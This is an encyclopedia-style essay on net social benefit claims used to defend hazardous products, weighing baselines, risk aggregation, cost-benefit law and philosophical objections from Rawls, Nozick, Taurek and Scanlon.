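# Net social benefit claims offered to justify hazardous products

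## What a net social benefit claim says

A net social benefit claim is an argument that a product should be permitted because its total benefits to society exceed its total harms. Companies have made such claims for fuels, pesticides, building materials and medicines that injured or killed people. Governments reason in a similar way about their own rules. Under Executive Order 12866, US federal agencies should select the regulatory approaches that "maximize net benefits," and the 2023 edition of *Circular A-4*, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), repeats the instruction. OMB withdrew that edition in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but both editions use the same kind of calculation.

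Defenders have made this claim for very different products. Leaded gasoline kept engines from knocking and was expected to stretch the supply of petroleum, and in 1925 an executive of the company behind the additive called it an apparent "gift of God." DDT, an insecticide, killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria but also built up in wildlife. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral, protected buildings and ships from fire, but its dust caused fatal diseases in many people who worked with it. Vioxx, a painkiller made by the drug company Merck, caused fewer stomach bleeds but more heart attacks than older painkillers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, promise that their technology will bring cures and abundance, but some of their leaders say it could cause a catastrophe.

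### The two premises

Take a firm whose product sometimes kills people. Its argument runs like this:

1. The product's total benefits exceed its total harms.
2. If a product's total benefits exceed its total harms, making and selling it is permissible.
3. So making and selling this product is permissible.

The first premise is mostly factual, and trial data and death records can confirm or refute it. It also requires some value judgments. To weigh a stomach bleed against a heart attack, someone has to decide how bad each is, and no trial measures that. The second premise is moral, and no count of lives saved can establish it. A critic can therefore accept all of the firm's figures and still reject the conclusion, and producing more figures would not answer that objection.

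### Hazard and risk

Most dangerous products harm only some of the people who come near them, so the first premise is usually about the probability of harm. Regulators distinguish between hazard and risk. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and its 2021 lexicon includes ill health, environmental damage and economic loss as harms alongside injury. Risk depends on the level of the hazard and on how likely it is to cause harm. The glossary in the European Commission's *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures* adds that the harm follows exposure. Asbestos sealed inside a wall presents the same hazard as asbestos dust in the air of a workshop, but a much lower risk.

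To include a risk in a sum, analysts usually multiply the probability of a bad event by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists this as one of five common meanings of the word, and dates its use in risk analysis to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. If severity is measured in deaths, the result is the average number of deaths to expect. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies is 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die is 0.0005. Anyone who ranks risks by expected deaths must therefore prefer the second, even though it could kill far more people. Many people would hesitate over that, and the encyclopedia gives it as a standard criticism of the method.

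### Compared with what

Benefits and harms are differences between one situation and another. The first premise is therefore incomplete until someone names the second situation. That is the baseline: what the product is compared with, either no product at all or the best available alternative. In symbols, write *w* for how well off a person is. Then

net benefit of A = the sum, over every person, of (*w* with A − *w* under the baseline).

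An invented example shows how much depends on the last term. Product A saves 1,000 lives and kills 100 people. Product B, which does the same job, saves 950 lives and kills 5. Suppose every life counts equally, nothing else matters, and society will use one product or the other.

| Option | Lives saved | People killed | Net, against no product | Net, against the best other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
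| No product | 0 | 0 | 0 | −945 |
| A | 1,000 | 100 | +900 | −45 |
| B | 950 | 5 | +945 | +45 |

The maker of A can truthfully claim a net gain of 900 lives and say that A saves more people than any rival. A is the same product in both of the right-hand columns, but choosing it over B saves 50 more people and kills 95 more, a net loss of 45 lives.

The maker might prefer to quote a ratio, since ten people saved for every one killed sounds favorable. In its answers to questions about the circular, OMB told agencies to emphasize net benefits over ratios and to report the costs and benefits of reasonable alternatives beside those of the proposed action. A report on acceptable risk on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, goes further and concludes that deciding which risks are acceptable always means choosing between alternatives, and that no all-purpose number can express "acceptable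 risk" for a society. On that view, A's figure of 900 cannot show that A is acceptable, however carefully the firm calculated it.

Finding the right baseline takes some work because conditions change while a product is on sale. The Mercatus Center, a research center that has graded the analyses behind US federal rules, asks whether an agency has described the likely state of the world without the rule "not just now but in the future." The same question applies to products. If B will reach the market in two years, A may save lives on balance until then and cause a net loss of life afterwards. The center's example of good practice is a 2011 proposal by the US Department of Transportation to require electronic recorders in certain commercial vehicles. The department tested each version of the rule against three baselines and accounted for a fall in violations and crashes that had begun before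 the rule. Otherwise, it could have credited the recorders with preventing crashes that would not have happened anyway.

Both sides in a dispute over a product can skew the comparison. A critic can choose a B that exists only in a laboratory or costs too much for most of the people who need it. A manufacturer can deny that any B exists, which leaves "nothing" as the only baseline. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that executives in the leaded gasoline business falsely denied that alternatives existed. Both sides also tend to forget the alternative of selling A under tighter rules, such as for fewer uses or only to people whom B cannot help.

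### Why a positive sum may not be enough

Even if there is no B and A saves 900 more people than it kills, the second premise still needs a defense.

A net social benefit claim relies on aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across different people to reach one total. Aggregation is hard to do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a well-known case in which a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. Most people think the lifeguard should go to the five, and the simplest explanation is that five deaths are worse than one. But the lifeguard did not cause the danger, whereas the maker of A creates the danger that kills its 100 victims. It does not follow from the lifeguard's case that the same addition would justify creating that danger.

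Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has made this point for decades. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) calls it a myth that people should decide about risks by weighing total risks against total benefits. He objects that the totals are the same no matter who gets the benefits and who gets the risks, though he says the idea looks almost obviously true. In his example, the economic gain to the whole population from a polluting factory in Sweden may outweigh the total harm to health, but the neighbors bear all of the harm and receive only a small share of the gain. Likewise, product A's net figure is 900 whether the 100 dead are its customers or people who lived downwind of the plant.

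In *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, Hansson (2004) contrasts ordinary risk analysis, which accepts an option if the sum of everyone's benefits outweighs the sum of everyone's risks, with the ethics of clinical trials, where the benefits to each participant should outweigh the risks to that same participant. The clinical standard is much stricter. Hansson thinks the difference arose from habit and social relations, without anyone first working out a justification for it. If so, a firm cannot defend the second premise just by noting that regulators already add up risks and benefits across people, since doctors who run trials weigh them for each participant.

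The people downwind of the plant are third parties, meaning that they face a product's risk but don't make it, sell it or choose to use it. The contractualism entry gives a pure example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life and lives under a flight path on which nobody consulted him. Debris from a passing plane kills him. A passenger on that plane at least got a journey in return for the risk. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes more roughly between societal risks, such as those from a liquefied gas plant, which other people tend to impose, and individual risks, such as those from a fatty diet, which people are freer to choose. She finds societal risks more ethically controversial because they leave people less choice.

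Choice involves consent, a person's own agreement to bear a risk. The encyclopedia's entry on risk separates the risks that people take on voluntarily from those that others impose on them, and divides the imposed ones by whether the person accepts them. If everyone's actual consent were required, any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and, as the entry points out, people would constantly block one another. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues for the much weaker requirement that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of all the people who may face it.

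Even where nobody has a veto, the chance to avoid a risk seems to matter apart from the number of people hurt. Suppose city officials must dig up toxic waste near some houses. They can put up barriers and warn everybody, or do the work in secret. They know the warnings will attract some curious people, so more people will damage their lungs than if the work were secret. The contractualism entry discusses this case and treats it as intuitive that the officials should still warn people. Someone who judges only by the number of injuries would have to choose secrecy.

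Benefit can also be judged ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what actually happens to each person. The contractualism entry illustrates the difference with Bob, who lives in a big city, drives everywhere and enjoys goods that reach him by road. A driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. Bob had good reason ex ante to accept a city with cars, because he could expect large benefits at a very small risk of death, but ex post he would have been better off in a city without them.

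Product A also looks different from these two standpoints. If a million people all face the same odds, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance that A will save them and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will kill them. Without B as an option, most would probably accept those odds. Afterwards, 100 of them are dead, and their families may not accept the earlier odds as a justification. If the 100 instead come from a group of neighbors who never use A, those neighbors have a complaint from the start, as Jeb did. The philosopher Bastian Steuwer reports that writers on the subject usually describe the first standpoint as concerned with prospects and the second with outcomes, though he finds that framing of the debate unhelpful.

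### The questions that divide people

Some disputes about hazardous products arise because people use different baselines. Two people can agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about A because one compares it with having no product and the other compares it with B.

Others are about who gains and who bears the risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes that analysts first sort the people concerned into three roles: those who face the risk, those who benefit, and those who decide. One person can hold several roles, and analysts are asked to look for ethically troubling combinations. A motorist holds all three roles, at least in part, while Jeb only faces the risk.

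A firm that calculates the net benefit of its own product is an interested judge, a party with a stake in the question it decides. It may still get the answer right, but it also chooses the baseline and often knows more about the harms than anyone who could check its work.

Finally, people disagree about how much it matters whether a mistake can be undone. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly, according to the encyclopedia's entry on risk. Engineers then studied real accidents and changed the design, which made such injuries rarer and less severe. They could do this because the injuries appeared one at a time and later cars could have better bags. Irreversible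 harm can't be undone or halted once discovered, so it would leave no chance for this kind of correction, and people disagree about whether any total benefit could justify risking it.

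## The view that a large enough total benefit justifies the risk

Some people accept the second premise as it stands and think a large enough total benefit justifies a product's risks, including the risks to people who never agreed to bear them. Utilitarians hold this view on moral grounds, many economists hold a version that measures benefits and risks in money, and American courts weigh benefits against risks in a similar way in accident cases.

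### The utilitarian argument

Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on well-being and count everyone's well-being equally. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) states one common version of the rule, that an act is permissible if and only if it is at least as good as every available alternative. A utilitarian who follows this rule would therefore reject an option if a better one were available, however many lives the rejected option would save.

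Suppose B doesn't exist, and A is a medicine that kills 100 people and saves 1,000. If the authorities ban it, 900 more people die. A utilitarian gives each of the 100 the same weight as each of the 1,000, and thinks that anyone who supports the ban must explain to the larger group why their deaths matter less. Refusing to add up the deaths doesn't avoid the choice, since people die either way.

### The same argument in money

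Lives are easy to count, but most products also bring comfort, income or saved time, and no instrument measures well-being. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, the British economist John Hicks (1939) compared measuring it to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. Economists such as Hicks wanted a way to judge policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

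Money gave them a common unit. Economists measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get it, and they treat safety in the same way. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. As the U.S. Department of Transportation explains, the figure comes from what people will pay to reduce risks that could kill them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then

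value of a statistical life = $142 ÷ (1/100,000) = $14.2 million.

Together the 100,000 people would pay $14.2 million, and removing the risk would prevent one expected death. This doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for $14.2 million. Most people would refuse any sum, so the method uses small risks to many people rather than the certain death of one.

A hypothetical product saves no lives, but each of its ten million customers values it at $150 a year more than they pay for it. Its fumes kill 100 people a year who never use it. The customers gain $1.5 billion a year. At the department's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the deaths count as a loss of $1.42 billion. If there are no other costs, the benefits exceed the costs by $80 million. The costs would exceed the benefits if the value of a statistical life were above $15 million, and the department's figure has risen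 from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes have grown.

The customers in this example could, in theory, hand over $1.42 billion and still be $80 million better off. This meets the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The economist Nicholas Kaldor applied the test to the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to Feldman's encyclopedia entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought it was enough to show that the rest of the community would still gain after fully compensating the landowners, and that whether to pay them was a political question. Benefit–cost analysis, which US agencies use for major rules, applies the same reasoning to sums of money.

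Feldman describes a proof by the economist Tibor Scitovsky that the test can approve both a change and its reversal. Adam gains from the change and could compensate Eve, but once they have made it, Eve would gain from going back and could compensate Adam. This can happen when a change makes one good more plentiful and another scarcer. Scitovsky called the result absurd and proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Standard benefit–cost studies avoid the problem by assuming that relative prices stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a new painkiller, but much less so for a technology that changes most prices.

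A more familiar weakness is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. If a change is worth $100 to a millionaire and costs a poor family $90, it passes the cost-benefit test. A utilitarian would object, because the family probably suffers more than the millionaire gains. Using one value of life for everybody removes this bias from the valuation of deaths but not from the other costs and benefits.

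### Deaths for convenience

Norcross argues that most people already accept road deaths for the sake of convenience, even though a product that kills 100 people for the convenience of ten million sounds hard to defend. A US speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many lives each year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. Some readers respond that it is obliged, but the same argument then applies to a limit of 40, then 30, and finally to abolishing private cars.

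The legal scholar Guido Calabresi saw the same conflict in accident law. *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating, 2005) summarizes his view that Americans profess that life is "a pearl beyond price" but also know that some accidents are "worth having," because not every safety measure is worth its cost.

Norcross uses the speed limit to defend a claim that most people find outrageous, that preventing some finite number of mild headaches would justify killing an innocent person. He also argues for the claim in small steps. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations. Further down the scale, one broken ankle is less bad than a great many sprained ankles, and one sprained ankle is less bad than a great many mild headaches. If "better than" carries over from each step to the next, one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. Anyone who rejects the first step has to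 say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Supporters of limited aggregation, who add up claims only when each is serious enough relative to the competing claim, try to break the chain elsewhere.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross argues for a similar conclusion from judgments about risk. He says most people would agree that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. They would also rather have five million people face that risk than have five million people suffer a moderate headache for a day. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches. The first judgment is easier to reject than the second, because someone who cares about each person's prospects may prefer five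 million tiny risks to one certain death, even though more people would probably die.

Critics of the speed-limit argument propose differences between the two cases, several of which would also matter for a hazardous product. They point out that drivers choose to drive, benefit from fast roads and can vote for the government that sets the limits. Norcross answers that many victims are children, who cannot vote. He adds that higher speeds burn more fuel, and the extra pollution kills people who may never go near a car. Those people are fully third parties, yet hardly anyone proposes a lower limit for their sake.

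Another suggestion is that allowing fast driving differs from killing someone to cure headaches because the government only lets people die. Norcross argues that letting enough people die is at least as bad as killing one. In his example, a bomb will destroy all life on Earth unless Jane, a crack shot, kills an innocent man who has wandered into the area that triggers it. Clearly she may shoot. But killing one person could still be as bad as letting ten or a hundred die, as Norcross allows. Product A would then fail, because it passes only if killing one person is less bad than failing to save ten.

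The speed-limit example is also weaker than it looks. Vox reported that after Washington state raised the limit on rural highways in 1987, the rate of fatal crashes there jumped compared with urban highways whose limits had not changed. According to the same article, research consistently found that the deaths from higher limits outweighed the time saved. If so, those increases failed a benefit–cost test, and the public accepted them anyway. People's tolerance of road deaths supports the idea that convenience can sometimes outweigh a life, but is a poor guide to when that is true.

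### The cost of caution

Deaths caused by the late arrival of a useful product count as much as deaths caused by the product itself, but they are much harder to see. When a new drug kills a patient, the victim can be identified from medical records, and the family may sue. When a patient dies of an ordinary disease a year before the cure is approved, few people attribute the death to the delay.

*Negligence* (1999), a law and philosophy article, gives the example of Beatrice, who drives dangerously fast to a business meeting. She reasonably believes that missing it would delay a new system for delivering health care, and that several people might die as a result. She could not name any of those people, but she could easily identify a pedestrian in front of her car.

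Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference whether anyone can identify the victims. In one of his cases, a dictator plans to gas two prisoners and then decides to spare one, chosen by a truly random computer. The vice president unplugs the computer and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, but the vice president has done something as bad as killing one person. Norcross thinks people respond differently to identifiable victims for psychological reasons, pointing out that people donate generously to one sick child on television but may give less when a disaster threatens thousands.

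The harm done by delay depends on the product. Suppose a product would save 1,000 people and kill 100 in every year on the market. Delaying it by a year for further study loses 900 lives on balance. If the study leads to a redesign that cuts the deaths to 40 a year, the delay saves 60 lives in each later year and takes 15 years to make up for the 900 lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a related calculation about advanced AI.

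The result changes if nobody knows how dangerous A is. Suppose there is a one in four chance that A really kills 5,000 people a year, for a net loss of 4,000. The expected result of selling it immediately is then

(3/4 × 900) − (1/4 × 4,000) = −325 lives in the first year.

Waiting is now better even without counting the later years. A regulator who demands proof of safety can cause deaths by delaying a product, as manufacturers often say. But arguing for a faster release requires a reasonable estimate of the harm, and often only the study that the manufacturer wants to skip could provide one.

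### The balance in law

American judges have used similar arithmetic for decades. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge owner was careless because the barge's attendant had left it. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

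Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 500 chance each day of an accident that costs $25,000. The expected loss is $50 a day, so the owner should hire an attendant if one costs $40 a day. In a quiet harbor where the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $25, and the owner need not hire one. Hand had no such figures, but he concluded from the crowded wartime harbor and the short January days that someone should have been aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

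Hand's formula concerns one precaution at a time. A manufacturer can sell something worth billions and still be negligent for leaving out a ten-dollar guard. The same is true of the risk-utility test, in which courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness to decide whether its design is defective. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted the test in 1998 in its third *Restatement* on product liability. The *Restatement* requires the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that the drafters openly admitted they were returning to Hand's formula.

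Under that rule, the maker of product A could not win a case just by proving that A saved 900 more people than it killed. If B was a practical alternative design at a reasonable cost, A may be defective.

Clune counts sixteen jurisdictions that combine a risk-utility test with a required alternative design, and seven states that keep the older consumer expectations test, which is based on whether a product is more dangerous than its users would expect. Clune defends the older test partly because manufacturers often hold the evidence that injured people need for a risk-utility case.

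When no safer design exists, the manufacturer usually wins. In the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Parish v. Icon Health & Fitness, Inc* (2006), James Parish had become quadriplegic after trying a back somersault on his brother's trampoline. He offered no alternative design and argued that no backyard trampoline could be safe. The *Restatement* allows an exception for very dangerous products with little social value, such as an exploding cigar that sets someone's beard on fire. The judges refused to put trampolines in that class. About 14 million people used them, only 0.5 percent of jumpers were injured in 2002, and the benefits included exercise and therapy for children with cystic fibrosis.

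The judges did not quantify those benefits. The *Restatement* passage they quoted says legislatures and agencies are better placed than courts to decide whether people should be able to buy common but dangerous products. A court's refusal to hold a company liable is therefore weak evidence that the company's product does more good than harm.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Parish lost his case, so the company paid him nothing for his injury, while millions of other people went on enjoying trampolines. The Kaldor–Hicks test allows the same outcome. A product can pass if the people who benefit from it could compensate the people it harms, even if they never do, so someone widowed by the product may receive nothing.

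Hicks wrote that reformers had usually not paid compensation and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims." He didn't think compensation was always due, but he urged economists to consider each reform together with some way of making up the losses. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had argued in 1894 that compensation should count in economic policy only if someone actually pays it.

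Defenders reply that gains and losses even out over many policies. Someone who loses from a new road may gain from a new vaccine, so a society that always chooses the larger total should leave nearly everyone better off. Suppose each of 100 policies gives half the population a gain of 3 and the other half a loss of 1, with a fresh coin toss for every person each time. The average person would finish 100 ahead. A person would finish behind only by winning fewer than 25 of the 100 tosses, which would happen to fewer than one person in a million.

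The reply depends heavily on the coin tosses. If the same people lose every time, they finish 100 behind, and this is a realistic worry for hazardous products. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, points out that deadly environmental risks tend to fall on people who don't benefit from the activity that causes them. A family that lives beside a factory because the rent is low may live beside the next factory too. The reply also assumes that losers live to collect their later gains, which is true of someone who loses money on a road scheme but not of someone killed by the first policy.

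One answer is to require companies to actually pay the people they harm. In some cases courts impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. A company that paid every victim in full and still made a profit would have much better evidence of a net benefit than a forecast provides. But it could not compensate the dead, only their families, and victims would receive payment only if they could prove what had injured them.

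### When the sum is negative or false

Anyone who holds this view has to oppose a product whose total harms exceed its benefits, however profitable or popular it is. Comparing total harms and benefits has often supported stricter rules, as in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1985 analysis of lead in gasoline.

The total must also include the benefits and harms to everyone affected. In the popular story of the Ford Pinto, the company decided that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the car. *Negligence* calls the example mythical and notes that the study behind it dealt with rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Even if the story were accurate, it would illustrate utilitarianism poorly, because what a company expects to pay in lawsuits is not the same as the harm to its victims.

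Governments can also leave out half of the calculation. A January 2025 executive order tells US agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* explains that agencies then effectively compare costs with cost savings instead of benefits with costs. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2025 memo that lets agencies count some benefits of deregulation without quantifying them, including "increases in the scope of private freedom." A rule that saves many lives at a modest cost could be rejected under these policies, so anyone who consistently judges rules by their net benefit should object.

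A positive total also does not give a company permission to hide its figures. A manufacturer that hides deaths usually causes more of them, because doctors and customers who don't know about a danger cannot switch to something safer or keep the product for the people who need it most. Secrecy can occasionally prevent injuries, as in the case of the toxic waste. Under the *Restatement*, a product can be defective because its maker left out a reasonable warning, even if nobody could have designed it better.

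## The view that gains to some cannot offset harm to others

Some philosophers would reject a company's net benefit argument even if the company published all its figures, counted every death at full weight and still showed a large net benefit. They would object that the people who gain and the people who die are different people, and that a gain to one does not make up for another's loss. This objection, the separateness of persons, applies to the second premise of a net social benefit claim.

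### Separate persons

In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argues that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He explains its appeal by comparing it to individual choice. A person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, at least if it affects nobody else. Utilitarians apply the same rule to a whole society and balance one member's losses against another's gains. To do so, they imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and then satisfies them as fully as possible. Rawls objects that this fuses many people into one.

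A utilitarian can reply that rules protecting individuals usually produce the most satisfaction. Rawls thinks this makes the protection depend on whether they do, whereas justice gives each person a claim that the welfare of everyone else cannot override. But he was writing about a society's constitution and main economic institutions, and he warned that his principles might not suit smaller matters. He also admitted that he had probably put his opening statements about justice too strongly. His argument counts against one way of defending a dangerous product, but it doesn't establish which products a regulator should ban.

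Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, reached a stricter conclusion from the same idea. People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, so the same person suffers and benefits. Nozick argues that a society has no life of its own, so it cannot benefit from a sacrifice in this way. Someone who is used to benefit others gets no greater good in return, and Nozick thinks this fails to respect the fact that "his is the only life he has."

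Nozick treats rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose a mob is killing people over a crime, and the authorities could calm it by punishing someone they know to be innocent. That might reduce the total number of rights violations, but Nozick's view still forbids it, because the innocent person's rights limit what the authorities may do even to protect other people's rights. He leaves open whether someone may break a constraint to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror."

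Defenders of adding up gains and losses across people have an answer to Nozick. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) points out that one can weigh one person's gain against another's loss without believing in a social entity. It is enough to think, as most people do, that harm to ten people is worse than similar harm to one. A utilitarian can agree that people lead separate lives and still think that more deaths are worse than fewer, so opponents need a further argument against adding.

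### Whether the numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines that he owns a drug that six people need to survive. One, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the five should get it.

Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. He thinks David may keep it without wronging anyone. If the others told David that five deaths were worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and no one would lose more than one life.

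Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, another owner who cares about David may save him too. A mere preference for David could hardly cancel a duty to save the five, so Taurek concludes that the number of deaths does not create such a duty. An owner who cares equally about all six should toss a coin, which gives each of them a 50 percent chance. Taurek would do the same if it were fifty people against one.

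He reasons about pain in the same way. No one suffers a migraine because many people have minor headaches, so he sees no reason to ask one person to suffer a severe pain to spare a crowd a slight one. He would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because five are worth more to him than one, but he does not value people this way, since they matter to him because of what each of them stands to lose.

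The weakest step is the one from David to another owner of the drug. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) tests it on a harder case that Taurek also discusses, where a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek thinks the owner of the arm may save it and let the other person die, and that the rescuer may therefore do the same. Parfit asks whether the two are in the same position. To save the other person's life, the owner would have to give up his own arm, while the rescuer would give up nothing.

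On a more moderate view, the number of people saved matters, but fairness can sometimes outweigh a small difference in numbers. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, suggests that a rescuer might toss a coin to choose between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, because giving everyone a chance could matter more than saving one extra life.

Taurek allows numbers to matter in one kind of case, where the people at risk could all agree in advance to save the larger group. In his example, a volcano threatens an island, and a Coast Guard ship can reach either the many people in the north or the few in the south. The islanders could all agree to such a rule if they owned the ship together and did not know where they would be when the volcano erupted. Likewise, if the six people who need the drug had bought it together before learning who would need the full dose, a rule of saving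 the five would have given each of them a 5 in 6 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 2 for a coin toss.

Such an agreement is much harder to reach if most islanders live permanently in the north. The southerners then know that the rule will leave them behind, much as people living beside a factory know that they will breathe its fumes. Taurek's argument also does not justify a company's harming those neighbors. His cases are about whom to help, and he says the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug.

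### The transmitter room

The best-known example used to argue against adding up small benefits comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes it. In the example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait.

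If everyone's experiences are added up, the number of viewers matters. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of the broadcast is one ten-millionth as bad as Jones's hour of shocks. With a billion viewers, interrupting the broadcast would then be a hundred times as bad as leaving him there.

Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once, whatever the size of the audience. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. The grounds for rejecting a principle must come from individuals, taken one at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, but no viewer can object to anything worse than missing part of a match.

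This comparison explains the verdict on Jones but makes rescues harder to explain. Politika discusses his case alongside a version of the lifeguard's choice, in which two people are on one island and one is on another. Neither of the two has a stronger complaint than the person alone, because each of the three could die.

Scanlon and the American philosopher Frances Kamm have both defended the answer that an additional person's claim breaks a tie. With one person on each island, the claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that his or her presence made no difference. This argument for saving the two doesn't assume that two deaths add up to a larger loss. Taurek would still toss the coin, and he could ask why equal concern for the newcomer requires giving the person alone no chance.

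Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, joked that some Harvard philosophers might free Jones immediately but doubted that most people shared that conviction. His remark is thin evidence about public opinion, but it points to a weakness in the case, which depends on the reader's sense that Jones must come first. Norcross, who thinks enough headaches could outweigh a death, would presumably let a large enough audience finish watching.

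### A right not to be put at risk

Jones is already in pain, whereas most people near a dangerous factory will never be hurt by it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher of rights, examined the connection between harm and risk in her 1980s essay *Imposing Risks*. In one of her cases, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbor's death. Thomson holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Both judgments are appealing, but they are hard to reconcile because she caused the death by turning on the stove.

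In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith describes someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire, and the man never finds out. He has suffered no harm, yet most people would say that the shooter violated his rights. No amount of pleasure could justify pulling the trigger, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and a court could punish the shooter afterwards. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

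Making toast puts the neighbors at risk, since a toaster can start a fire. If people have an absolute right not to be put at risk, then nobody may make toast, drive a car or heat a house without the consent of everyone who might be hurt. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. According to Stockholm University, it arises for Nozick because he treats rights as absolute and the right against a risk as just as strong as the right against the harm itself. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm examines two possible solutions: a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and a weaker right that people may sometimes infringe if they pay compensation.

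#### Thresholds

Thomson argued that avoiding paralysis would require a threshold for permissible risk. Nozick also considered a threshold, based on expected harm, but could not find a principled place to set it. The natural choice is the smallest certain harm that violates a right. But in the tradition he was defending, stealing even a penny violates a right, so almost any risk of death would exceed the threshold.

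Smith raises two further difficulties. For the first, suppose the threshold is a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. Someone puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping man. The chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the act still seems to violate his rights.

The other difficulty bears directly on pollution. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical into a pond that he shares with one neighbor, who then faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Or he can dump it into a river, where a million people downstream each face a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, dumping it in the pond violates somebody's right and dumping it in the river violates nobody's. But if the risks are independent,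 the chance that the river hurts at least one person is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

The river would harm one person on average, a thousand times as many as the pond. A company could exploit such a threshold by building a taller chimney, which would spread the same danger over more people.

#### Weaker rights

McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk, however small, but denies that rights are absolute. A person who will die without a drug may take it from someone else's large stockpile if there is no time to ask. Taking it infringes the owner's right, but the reason is good enough to make this permissible. Making toast would likewise be permissible, even though the small risk it creates infringes the neighbors' rights. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to override, since the desire for toast is a trivial reason.

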